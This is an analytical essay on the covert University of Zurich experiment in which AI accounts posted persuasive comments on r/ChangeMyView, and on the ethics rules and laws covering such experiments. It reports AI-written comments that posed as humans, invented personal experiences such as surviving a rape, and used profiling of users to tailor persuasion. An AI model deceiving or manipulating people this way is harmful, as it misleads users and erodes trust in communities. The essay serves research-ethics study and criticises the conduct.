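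The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly and supervise AI experiments on people more strictly. They also wanted a requirement that researchers get explicit permission from moderators before any study involving interaction with users. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, describes more than a month of exchanges before the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

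The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April, in a long post with examples of the comments and the names of the 13 accounts still active. They locked the comments but left them up so people could read them in context. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. He had given up most other social media because of its hostility and had valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He also thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

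Researchers in the field were harsher. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about damage to the forum itself. If users can no longer trust that they are arguing with people, they have less reason to take part, which harms many more people than those who received an AI reply.

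The forum had taken part in other studies, and one moderator gave Retraction Watch a list of them. The moderator said that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but that they would have refused this study.

The announcement of the study fell well short of the debriefing that worked in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. It went to the whole forum, but someone who had argued with one of the accounts months earlier might never have seen it. Nobody went through the false claims with the people who had read them. Users also soon had less chance to look back at the comments, because Reddit banned the accounts and hundreds of comments disappeared overnight, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

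### The researchers' defence

The researchers answered critics on Reddit under the name LLMResearchTeam. They mainly argued that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Earlier studies had mostly used paid participants in artificial settings. A malicious operator would not ask for consent, so the researchers thought a realistic test could not either.

The researchers also argued that they had kept the risk low. They had reviewed each comment by hand and said that none advocated harmful positions. That claim needs qualifying, because one comment the moderators cited accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people. The researchers pointed to more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas as evidence that the forum had received the comments well. But the users who gave them thought they were rewarding a person, often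 for sharing an experience, and might have responded differently if they had known that AI wrote the comments.

The argument for secrecy also does not explain part of the design. The researchers could have concealed that an AI was writing without having it claim to have survived a rape. If they had instructed it to argue only from public facts, posters would have been just as unaware of the experiment. The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission without informing every user, although a refusal would have ended the study. Whether a refusal should have been final depends on when, if ever, covert research is acceptable, and the argument for secrecy does not settle that.

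The researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", which Swissinfo quotes. They said the community's disappointment had made them regret the discomfort the study may have caused. They kept their names private, saying they feared reprisals.

### The dispute over publishing the results

The university at first rejected the moderators' request to stop publication. The head of the ethics committee told them it had no legal power to do so. The university also said that the project "yields important insights" and posed minimal risks, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. It repeated the researchers' view that the bot had done "little harm".

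The moderators objected that the insights were not new, since other researchers had already studied personalised persuasion and OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. OpenAI's method avoids exposing unwitting users to AI, but it is not a full substitute because it cannot show how the original posters would have reacted. The moderators also argued that, whatever the value of the results, accepting such work in journals would give other researchers a reason to experiment on communities without asking, because publications advance their careers.

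That argument concerns future victims, while the university was weighing harm already done. Discarding the data could not undo the deception, and publication would at least have let others learn from the results and check them. Both arguments have some merit. But a university that wants researchers to follow its committee's advice has a particular reason to care about the incentive, because advice that isn't legally binding works only if researchers stand to lose something by ignoring it.

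By 29 April, three days after the moderators' post, the university had announced that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. They withdrew public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy and linked to it. As a result, the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans has continued to circulate, and Horizons repeated it that August. The decision not to publish has probably limited scrutiny of the claim more than its spread, because outside researchers can check it only against the abstract and the released comments.

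### Who was responsible

The university has said publicly that the researchers were responsible for the project and its publication. In statements at the end of April, it said that the committee only makes recommendations and that the university would investigate what had happened. It told 404 Media that it could not name the researchers or "the department where the research took place", which suggested that the work was done in one of its departments.

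The university later gave Swissinfo a different account. It said the lead researcher had been an employee when the committee reviewed the plan, but had left in September 2024 and started the study only after that. It also said that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it was running.

This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning that the university told the moderators it had issued to the principal investigator. A university media officer confirmed the warning to Retraction Watch. A warning normally implies some authority over the person who receives it. The university's public statements do not show whether the principal investigator was someone other than the lead researcher who left, perhaps a senior academic who had signed the original application, or whether the university warned a former employee.

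The researchers continued to use the university's name, citing its approval in the draft and in their message to the moderators. The moderators had little reason to doubt that the study belonged to the university. But the committee had approved a different kind of argument from the one the researchers used, and if the lead researcher had already left, the project no longer had the same institution behind it either. Nobody seems to have asked the committee whether its review still applied.

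Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner of the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo in 2025 that she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study. She was concerned about possible breaches of data protection law, especially the profiling of users, but had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whom to investigate.

### What has happened since

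Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote on 28 April 2025 that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and that the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. He did not specify the demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also improved its automated tools for detecting accounts like those used in the experiment. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit did not ban the accounts before the moderators complained, if it could detect them. Reddit had hidden 21 of the 34 accounts by then, but the remaining 13 were enough to keep the experiment going for four months.

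Since then, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced any outcome of the legal demands or the internal investigation. The data protection commissioner does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry either. The known consequences are the warning, the ban on the accounts, the apology and the unpublished paper.

The university also promised that the ethics committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The committee's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), does not reflect that promise. It does not mention consulting online communities or their moderators. It still recommends group applications for larger projects, which can cover up to four years and include studies not yet planned in detail. Researchers need to apply again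 only if a change in their plans turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they are responsible for checking this themselves.

Under the guide, researchers who deceive participants or collect data covertly must explain this to them immediately after data collection ends. If the collection was covert, they also need each person's written consent before using the data. The Reddit study would have failed both requirements, since the researchers informed the moderators and left it to them to tell everyone else. But these rules protect people only if the committee hears about the study. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), its checklist for spring 2026, still leaves the person responsible for a study to fill it in and then decide whether to apply for review. The committee may have become stricter in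 practice without rewriting these documents, but a researcher who relied on them would not learn that it now expects anyone to ask a forum's permission.

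## The rules that already apply to experiments on online communities

The Zurich committee's guide applies only to researchers at one faculty. Other rules apply more widely, but each covers only certain institutions, professions or kinds of data, so an experiment on a forum may be covered by none of them. American regulations are particularly detailed about when researchers may proceed without consent, and are based on a short statement of principles from 1979.

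### The Belmont principles

In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated so they could follow the course of the disease, long after an effective treatment became available. In 1974 Congress created a commission on research ethics, which set out three principles in its Belmont Report. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, which normally requires informed consent. Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm and to weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits.

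The commission accepted that some studies have to hide something from participants. *Read the Belmont Report*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets three conditions for doing so. The concealment must be truly necessary to the goals of the research, any hidden risks must be no more than minimal, and researchers must have an adequate plan for debriefing participants, where appropriate, and for sharing the results with them. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully. An AI account that replied "no" when a forum user asked whether it was a bot would break that rule.

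These conditions suit people who know they are in a study. The commission thought it would often be enough to tell them that some features would stay hidden until the study ended. It recognised that research can harm society or particular groups, but it declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a later body.

### Who has to follow the American regulations

The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share, turns these principles into legal duties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), it applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many American universities apply the same standards to all their research as a matter of policy. A company that experiments on its users with its own money usually has no legal duty to follow them.

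Whether the Common Rule covers a study depends on who runs or pays for the research, not on where the participants live. It would therefore have applied to the Zurich experiment only if American federal money or regulation had been involved, however many of the forum's users were American. In 2013, an advisory committee to HHS similarly advised review boards that they can generally go by the researcher's jurisdiction for internet research.

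A Facebook experiment showed how much this leaves out. For one week in January 2012, the company changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts from their friends. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University wanted to know whether moods spread between people online. They published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014.

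Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever they loaded the feed. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, even smaller than the effect of eight weeks of covert steering on opinions about basic income. These effects were on what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. For example, someone whose friends all seem gloomy might keep good news to herself.

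The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell's review board had decided that the project did not need its approval, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal printed an "expression of concern". Its editor accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that Facebook's methods might not have respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Facebook defended the experiment as important, but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

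The gap comes partly from the definition of a human subject. The Common Rule defines one as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. If a company runs the experiment and academics only help to design it and interpret its results, the academics' university can conclude that its own staff did not intervene, interact with anyone or use identifiable private information. On the same basis, a chatbot company could test which hidden instruction does most to change Maria's mind about rent caps, and publish the results with professors as co-authors.

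### The exemption for harmless interventions

Some experiments that the Common Rule covers are exempt from most of its requirements. One exemption is for "benign behavioral interventions" on adults. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. Researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing.

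The exemption applies only if participants agree beforehand. If the researchers plan to deceive them about the nature or purpose of the research, they must tell participants, before they agree, that they will be unaware of it or misled about it. The researchers don't have to reveal what the deception is.

In recommendations published by HHS (2017), the advisory committee gave examples of studies that are and are not exempt. In one, customers booking a table at a restaurant agree to fill in a survey and are told that some aspects of the study will stay hidden until the end. The researchers then randomly vary whether the bill suggests a tip. This study is exempt. Filming pedestrians while secretly changing the timing of a crossing signal is not exempt, because the pedestrians never agreed to take part. In a third study, students agree to some concealment, and a fake match on a dating app then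 rejects them. This study is not exempt either, because many of the students would feel humiliated. Experiments that post covert comments on a forum have the same problem as the crossing-signal study, however mild the comments are, because the forum's users never agreed to take part.

The committee also interpreted "brief" strictly, as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. It considered two weeks of evening music in a nursing home harmless but too long to qualify. Its advice is not binding, and review offices may read the word differently. Yale and Columbia judged the eight-week basic-income experiment exempt. If they relied on this exemption, they read "brief" more broadly than the committee did.

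### Applying the waiver to a forum

An experiment that does not qualify for an exemption can still go ahead without consent if a review board grants a waiver. Suppose a federally funded team at an American university wants to test whether AI comments change people's minds about rent caps. It plans to post 500 AI-written comments over three months on a forum where tenants and landlords discuss housing. The accounts will look human, although the forum bans undisclosed bots. The team will count how many of the people it replies to say they have changed their minds.

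If the team only read the forum, it might need little or no review, since the Common Rule exempts some observation of public behaviour. Replying to people is an interaction, and the comments change their surroundings for research purposes, which is an intervention. To waive consent, the board must find and document that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants
- the team could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
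- if the research uses identifiable private information, the team could not practicably use that information in a form that does not identify people
- the waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare
- the participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate

"Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. People on a housing forum argue with strangers every day, so an accurate comment about rent caps adds little risk. An invented story about losing a child after an eviction could add much more, especially for a reader who has lost a child. The team would also struggle to tell whether someone was upset. The 2013 advisers thought some internet studies should not go ahead unless participants could reach a researcher immediately, but people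 who don't know they are in a study have no reason to contact a researcher.

The same advisers suggested counting hacking and phishing among the ordinary risks of life online. An awkward consequence of that reasoning is that researchers can more easily describe adding a fake account as an ordinary risk as people encounter more of them.

Whether the study is practicable without the waiver depends on the team's research question. A team can recruit volunteers to test whether AI arguments about rent caps persuade people, but telling participants about the bots would spoil a test of whether undetected bots persuade them. A team can therefore come close to satisfying this condition by choosing to study undetected bots. The board would still have to distinguish, as the Belmont commission did, between disclosure that would invalidate a study and disclosure that would merely inconvenience the researchers.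 The expectation that the forum would refuse is not a scientific reason to leave people uninformed.

The team may easily meet the condition on identifiable information if it uses only public posts. The 2013 advisers would treat what people deliberately post online as public unless the law or the site's terms indicate otherwise. They added that researchers should consider a community's stated norms even when these are not binding. It is unclear whether a username makes someone identifiable, because the regulation does not define how "readily" a researcher must be able to find out who the person is. If the team also wanted to search old posts for people's ethnicity, and those posts counted as identifiable private information, it would have to explain why it could not do the study without using them in identifiable form.

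The plan is weakest on rights and welfare. The Common Rule does not list the rights it refers to, and a forum's rule against bots may not give individual users a legal claim against a researcher. But people on this forum take part on the understanding that nobody will secretly use a bot on them, and the waiver would remove their chance to refuse. A board could reasonably find that this harms their interests even if every comment is polite and true.

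The team can inform people afterwards by sending each of them a private message, but the 2013 advisers warned that people leave a site, change their email address or never open the message. The regulation also calls for a debriefing only "whenever appropriate", which gives the board some discretion over whether to require one.

The experiment as planned should fail review. A board might approve it if the researchers used a forum that allows AI accounts, made only accurate arguments, and promptly notified everyone who received one. The Common Rule therefore makes covert experiments difficult but does not ban them outright.

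The regulation gives much less protection to the other people on the forum. Someone who reads an AI comment but never replies is probably not a human subject, because the team obtains no information about her. Thousands of people might read a popular discussion without the board having to consider consent for any of them. Boards need enough expertise to be sensitive to "community attitudes", but none of the five conditions requires a community's permission. Under the regulation, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. A board could consider a loss of trust in the forum, because the experiment itself would cause it, but the regulation refers to risks to "subjects", and a forum is not a subject.

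Newer official texts have not filled this gap. The government's Office for Human Research Protections acknowledged in slides from a webinar that the regulations do not specifically mention internet research (OHRP, 2014). The office's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) amended only the parts that protect particular groups, and made no substantive changes to them.

### Codes for psychologists and internet researchers

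Researchers have sometimes compared an open forum to a public park, where they may watch people without asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* explains that this comparison is unreliable because the line between public and private is much less clear online. The comparison is even less useful for an experiment, since a researcher who approaches strangers in a park under a false name is no longer just watching.

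Under the American Psychological Association's current ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants still have.

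A researcher who followed this standard on r/ChangeMyView would have had to contact each person who received an AI comment and offer to remove their data. But the code binds only members of the association and people whose university or licensing board has adopted it, so a computer scientist who runs the same experiment may have no duty to follow it.

The code's standards on consent and deception protect individual participants. A draft revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), extends the code to psychologists' dealings with groups, organisations and communities, and lists AI and social media among the areas it covers. Its principles include building trust with communities, but the association could punish breaches only of the detailed standards, not of the principles. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the association's convention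 programme, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, included a session on the current draft.

The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored, has been computer scientists' counterpart to Belmont since 2012. It keeps the three Belmont principles and adds respect for law and public interest. It recommends that researchers begin by identifying everyone with a stake in the study, including platform owners and users who are not subjects, so the silent readers of the housing forum would count. It also recommends that they check which contracts and private agreements apply to their work, which would include a forum's terms of use.

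These principles are weak because nobody has to follow them. When the department asked for comments on a draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2012) objected that non-binding principles are unenforceable and give individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow federal privacy laws instead.

The guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, address communities most directly. Published in 2002, 2012 and 2020, they are mostly questions for researchers to work through at each stage of a project. The 2002 version starts with the expectations that an online venue creates, including any posted policy. The 2012 version links a researcher's duty of protection to the vulnerability of "the community / author / participant". Under this approach, researchers would have to consider a forum's ban on bots from the start, even if no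 court would enforce it. However, the guidelines are meant to support judgement, and the association does not penalise researchers who answer the questions badly.

Dominique Sprumont of the Vaud ethics commission made much the same argument about the Reddit experiment, telling Swissinfo that the problem was not only deception but also "willfully breaking the rules of a community". None of these codes legally requires researchers to get a community's agreement.

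### Why the Zurich committee could only advise

Switzerland's Human Research Act, in force since 2014, requires researchers to get authorisation from an official ethics committee, such as Sprumont's, before they start a project that the Act covers. It applies to research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, when that research involves people, biological material or health-related personal data.

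An experiment on whether AI can change someone's opinion about teachers' pay is neither of these. The Act therefore did not require the Zurich researchers to seek authorisation, and it gave the faculty committee no power to grant or refuse it. The committee's role came from the university's own arrangements. A university can discipline staff who ignore the committee's advice, but it has little power over someone who has left.

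Whether a study needs authorisation can thus depend more on its subject than on how intrusive it is. The Act defines research on diseases to include research on preventing them. A covert experiment in persuading people to get vaccinated might need authorisation, while one that used an invented rape survivor to argue about social attitudes might not.

Even where the Act applies, researchers may withhold some information from participants if the method requires it and the risks and burdens are no more than minimal. They must then inform participants as soon as possible and get their consent before using their data. The Zurich faculty's guide has a similar requirement for covertly collected data, but lacks the Act's legal force.

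### Guessing someone's politics or ethnicity

Data-protection law applies whether or not an ethics committee has any power. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using personal data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The ban also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing a partner's name could reveal sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

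In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. Researchers who use a language model to guess a forum user's political views are therefore handling sensitive data even if the guess is wrong.

One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Someone who begins a post with "as a lifelong Democrat" has probably done that. If a model infers someone's politics from 100 comments about taxes and football, that person has published the comments but not the conclusion. Explicit consent is another exception, but covert research rules it out. Scientific research can also qualify, but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards.

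The GDPR can apply to researchers outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Building profiles of forum users from their posting histories may count as monitoring, so the regulation could cover a Swiss or American team that profiles users in the EU.

Swiss law also treats political views and ethnic origin as sensitive, but which law applies depends on who is responsible for the research. The federal data-protection act covers private individuals and companies. It can allow research without consent if, among other conditions, the researchers anonymise the data as soon as their purpose permits and publish nothing that identifies anyone. The University of Zurich, a public institution of the canton, comes under cantonal law instead. Dominika Blonski, the cantonal commissioner, supervises the canton's public bodies, while a federal commissioner supervises private individuals,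 so it mattered to her whether the university or individual researchers had run the Reddit experiment.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which seems to describe covert steering. But the ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

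The last condition would be hard to meet in Maria's case. Even if her chatbot's hidden instruction counts as deceptive, she has only become somewhat more favourable to rent caps. The Act's preamble mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests in particular. A small shift in opinion across millions of users might damage a democracy, but it does not easily fit a test that starts from a harmful decision.

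Under a separate duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers whose AI systems interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty does not require providers to reveal a chatbot's slant, so it would not help Maria. Researchers who approve each comment before it appears might argue that users are not interacting directly with the system.

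The Act places heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems intended to influence how people vote. The original text set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose delaying the ban on manipulation or the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI.

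For academic experiments, the Act's research exclusions may matter more than any of these dates. The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university team that builds a bot only to study persuasion could therefore claim the first exclusion even if it releases the bot on a real forum, while a company that tests a commercial chatbot on its customers could claim neither. Under the preamble, research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but researchers can often ignore the advice of the codes and committees that define and apply them.

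## Whether covert experiments can be justified, and what review should require

The rules allow some experiments on people who have not agreed to take part, so committees still have to decide when such an experiment is justified. Few researchers rule them out entirely, and the dispute is mostly about which exceptions to informed consent to allow. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) cites a survey of researchers who study online collaboration, in which 22% said informed consent is always necessary.

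### The case for experimenting without consent

Social scientists have experimented on strangers without their consent for decades. In a study published in 1969, Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had people stand on a pavement staring up at a tall building, and passers-by looked up too. Asking permission would have spoiled the experiment, and nobody was left worse off. In a more important study, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under names common among white or Black Americans. The applications with "white" names got more replies. Employers who had agreed to a test of discrimination would probably have treated both groups alike, so a study of volunteers could have missed the discrimination that real applicants face.

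Supporters of covert experiments on AI persuasion argue that people are on their guard when they know someone may be trying to influence them, and that a malicious operator won't warn them. If independent researchers don't run these experiments, the public may also have to rely on companies for the answers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products, and have long been a major source of funding for the field. A university team can experiment on a public forum without a company's internal data or funding.

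The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) questions whether people's objections to such experiments are consistent. She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris describe an "A/B illusion", a tendency to be suspicious of an experiment but not of an untested change imposed on everyone. Meyer argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing a policy on everyone based on intuition.

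Suppose the company behind Maria's chatbot thinks that shorter answers would help people in debt. It could switch all its users to short answers, and few would complain. If it instead gave short answers to a random half of them and compared how much debt each group paid off, it would be experimenting on people without their consent. Yet the experiment would give fewer people the untested version and show the company whether it worked.

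This is a good argument for testing a policy that someone has the authority to introduce and that people would accept untested. It would apply to forum moderators who were unsure whether to allow labelled AI comments and tried them in a random half of discussions. It does little to justify the Zurich experiment, because the researchers had no authority over r/ChangeMyView and its users would not have accepted a policy of answering their posts with comments from invented rape survivors.

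### The case for asking first

The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks, even low ones. On this view, a covert experiment wrongs people even if it does not hurt them, because they never agreed to provide that service.

Casey Fiesler also disputes that the Reddit experiment was harmless. In a post that Retraction Watch quotes, she wrote that deceiving and manipulating people in online communities without consent "is not 'low risk'", and she cited the forum's reaction as evidence of harm. Researchers have to count that distress as a harm of the experiment even if it came from learning about the experiment rather than from the comments, because they have a duty to tell people what they did.

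Malicious operators do not ask for consent, which is a reason to study them but does not show that researchers may behave the same way. Cory Alpert and David Adams of the University of Melbourne write in Pursuit that bad people will carry on regardless and that universities should set a higher standard. A covert experiment also adds to the problem it studies by putting more fake accounts on a forum.

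Economists object for a more practical reason. Krafft and colleagues explain that economics generally forbids deception, mainly because people who expect tricks behave differently in later experiments, including honest ones. Covert experiments may also harm the independent research that their supporters want to protect, by making it harder for other researchers to get data. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends outside study of technology, called the Zurich experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reprinted. The coalition says that companies have cited fears of unethical research when restricting outside researchers, while experimenting on their own users.

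The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, write that even a well-designed study would have been unethical if researchers had run it this way, because such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Dominique Sprumont of the Vaud ethics commission likewise objected that the researchers had wilfully broken a community's rules.

Matt Hodgkinson, a member of the Committee on Publication Ethics who was speaking for himself, told reporters that deception can sometimes be justified but that the Zurich experiment "feels excessive", according to the news site iAfrica. Whether an experiment is excessive depends on its design, and two later experiments were designed very differently from the Zurich one.

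### Awards from strangers

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a covert experiment that the London School of Economics (LSE) approved. It ran from April 2025, the month the moderators exposed the Zurich study, to January 2026. The researchers gave Reddit users awards, which appear as badges under a post and cost about a dollar each, to test whether encouragement from a bot affects people differently from encouragement from a person.

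The researchers first excluded forums devoted to politics, mental health or self-help. Their software then searched 12 large forums on subjects such as saving money, travel and books for recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users. It screened out sensitive subjects with a list of words and then with GPT-4, which left 2,442 cases. The researchers assigned these at random to nine conditions. In one, they only watched. In the other eight, the user received an award from either an account that looked human or one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

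People who received a lottery award from the bot posted less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. Still, they had expected awards to encourage people, and a review committee that shared this expectation might have seen no risk.

Oda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not obtain consent and that they used "a mild form of deception". The same software ran the human-looking accounts and the bot, and the praise was unrelated to what people had written, so someone who had posted a tip about packing a suitcase might have been complimented on their moral integrity. Reddit had also stopped letting outside software give awards automatically, so the researchers had a program operate the website as a person would. They collected the private replies that people sent to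 the study's accounts, many of them thank-you messages. They do not mention asking the moderators of the 12 forums for permission.

### Consent to possible persuasion

Before the first survey in their eight-week study of covert steering, Velez and colleagues told people how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not reveal that a chatbot might argue about basic income, or which side it would take. During the study, a monitoring system immediately alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could respond.

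The consent form left some ethical problems unresolved. In the pilot on social media, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to stop arguing if someone showed distress, but the one-sided version still affected a factual belief for weeks. The researchers describe no debriefing for either the pilot or the main experiment, although they were in regular contact with participants and could easily have corrected the impression.

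| | Zurich study | Reddit awards | Eight-week study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had agreed to | Nothing | Nothing | A study with possible persuasive information |
| What researchers hid | The AI, its invented lives and the profiling | Automation of the "human" accounts and random choice of praise | The subject and direction of the steering |
| Review | Approval or advice, depending on the account; the design later changed | Approved by LSE | Judged exempt by Yale and Columbia |
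| Protection during the study | A researcher read each comment | Filters for sensitive subjects | Instant alerts about unsafe exchanges |
| Debriefing | Researchers told moderators, who told the forum | Public post planned | None described |

### OpenAI's offline tests

OpenAI used r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher in New Zealand, told the country's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), that the company had a model write new replies to existing discussions. People then scored these replies and the human ones without knowing which were which. Pursuit reports that OpenAI recruited these raters for the task.

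This method makes the comparison between AI and humans fairer in one respect, because the scorers judge replies to the same posts. However, a score measures how persuasive a reply seems to someone whose own opinion isn't at issue, not whether it would change the poster's mind or for how long. The people who wrote the original posts hadn't agreed to this use either, but nobody tried to manipulate them. Offline tests are therefore good for choosing which models or arguments to test on volunteers, and they may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether a new model argues better than the last one.

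### Whether consent spoils the result

Lensen doubts that any ethics committee in New Zealand would accept the Zurich researchers' claim that prior consent was impractical. A committee would ask how they could redesign the experiment to get consent and still study the core of their question. Researchers can often do this, because people can agree to take part without knowing everything. Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that participants can consent to a study's risks even if researchers mislead them about its purpose. In the British contest between AI models and champion debaters, for example, people had agreed to a conversation but did not know whether their partner was human.

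Consent probably distorted the eight-week study, and Velez and colleagues list participants' awareness as a limitation. In the experiments on warnings, even the most effective ones cut persuasion by only about half. If the consent form had done the same, the true effect of covert steering would be about 0.07 SD instead of the measured 0.034. That would still be only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The form may have had less effect than that, because participants read it weeks before the steering began.

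A more serious problem is that consent changes who takes part. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters whom Velez and colleagues invited enrolled, and those who did may differ from other chatbot users in ways that cannot be corrected for. Covert experiments avoid this problem but have selection problems of their own. The Zurich team, for example, studied only people who had asked strangers to challenge their views.

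Requiring consent does rule out some questions. If researchers tell members of an ordinary forum to expect an AI account, they cannot learn how often members would normally spot one. But researchers can study the main question about persuasion, whether an AI can change people's minds when they think it is human, without experimenting on people who haven't consented. Krafft and colleagues suggest working with a website's owners, or building a new site, so that users can agree in advance to take part in experiments. People might be warier there than on an ordinary forum, but if AI accounts still persuaded them, the finding would be hard to dismiss.

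### Whether moderators can agree for a community

Hurst says that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authorities. The rule was originally meant for rural communities. She compares a forum to a school, where a researcher would ask the administration before starting. In her view, Reddit's moderators have a similar role because they have taken on a duty to protect a particular space and they enforce its rules.

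The comparison between moderators and schools works better for refusing an experiment than for consenting to one. A school is legally responsible for its pupils, whereas moderators are volunteers whom most users did not choose, so their agreement does not mean that each user has consented. But running an experiment after moderators refuse would break the terms on which people take part. Researchers should therefore need moderators' permission in addition to individual consent.

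A veto for moderators also needs limits. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a dispute in which moderators objected to researchers' use of public posts without consent. If moderators could forbid people to read and analyse what anyone can see, they could also block research into abuse on their own forum. One of the r/ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that researchers could study what users post but could not manipulate them. This narrower restriction is sensible because only manipulation changes what happens on the forum.

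Researchers could also seek users' consent without revealing the details. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article borrowed an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that a society can agree to keep war plans secret without seeing any particular plan. In the same way, researchers could ask a forum's users whether they would accept some undisclosed AI accounts over the coming year. The commenter expects most would say no, which would be a reason not to run the experiment. If they said yes, anyone who objected could stay away, and the others would still not know which accounts were AI.

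Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of openness. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency most when judging experiments on social media. More people chose it than any other factor, including the purpose of the research. Many were also sceptical of using bots.

### Silence and invented lives

Surveys cited by Krafft and colleagues found that both researchers and participants consider outright lies less acceptable than omissions. The Zurich team made a more unusual distinction. Its instructions to the models, which Willison quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, prohibited lying about facts but allowed inventing a persona with past experiences. But someone who reads a stranger's account of being assaulted takes the assault as a fact, so inventing that experience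 is also lying about facts.

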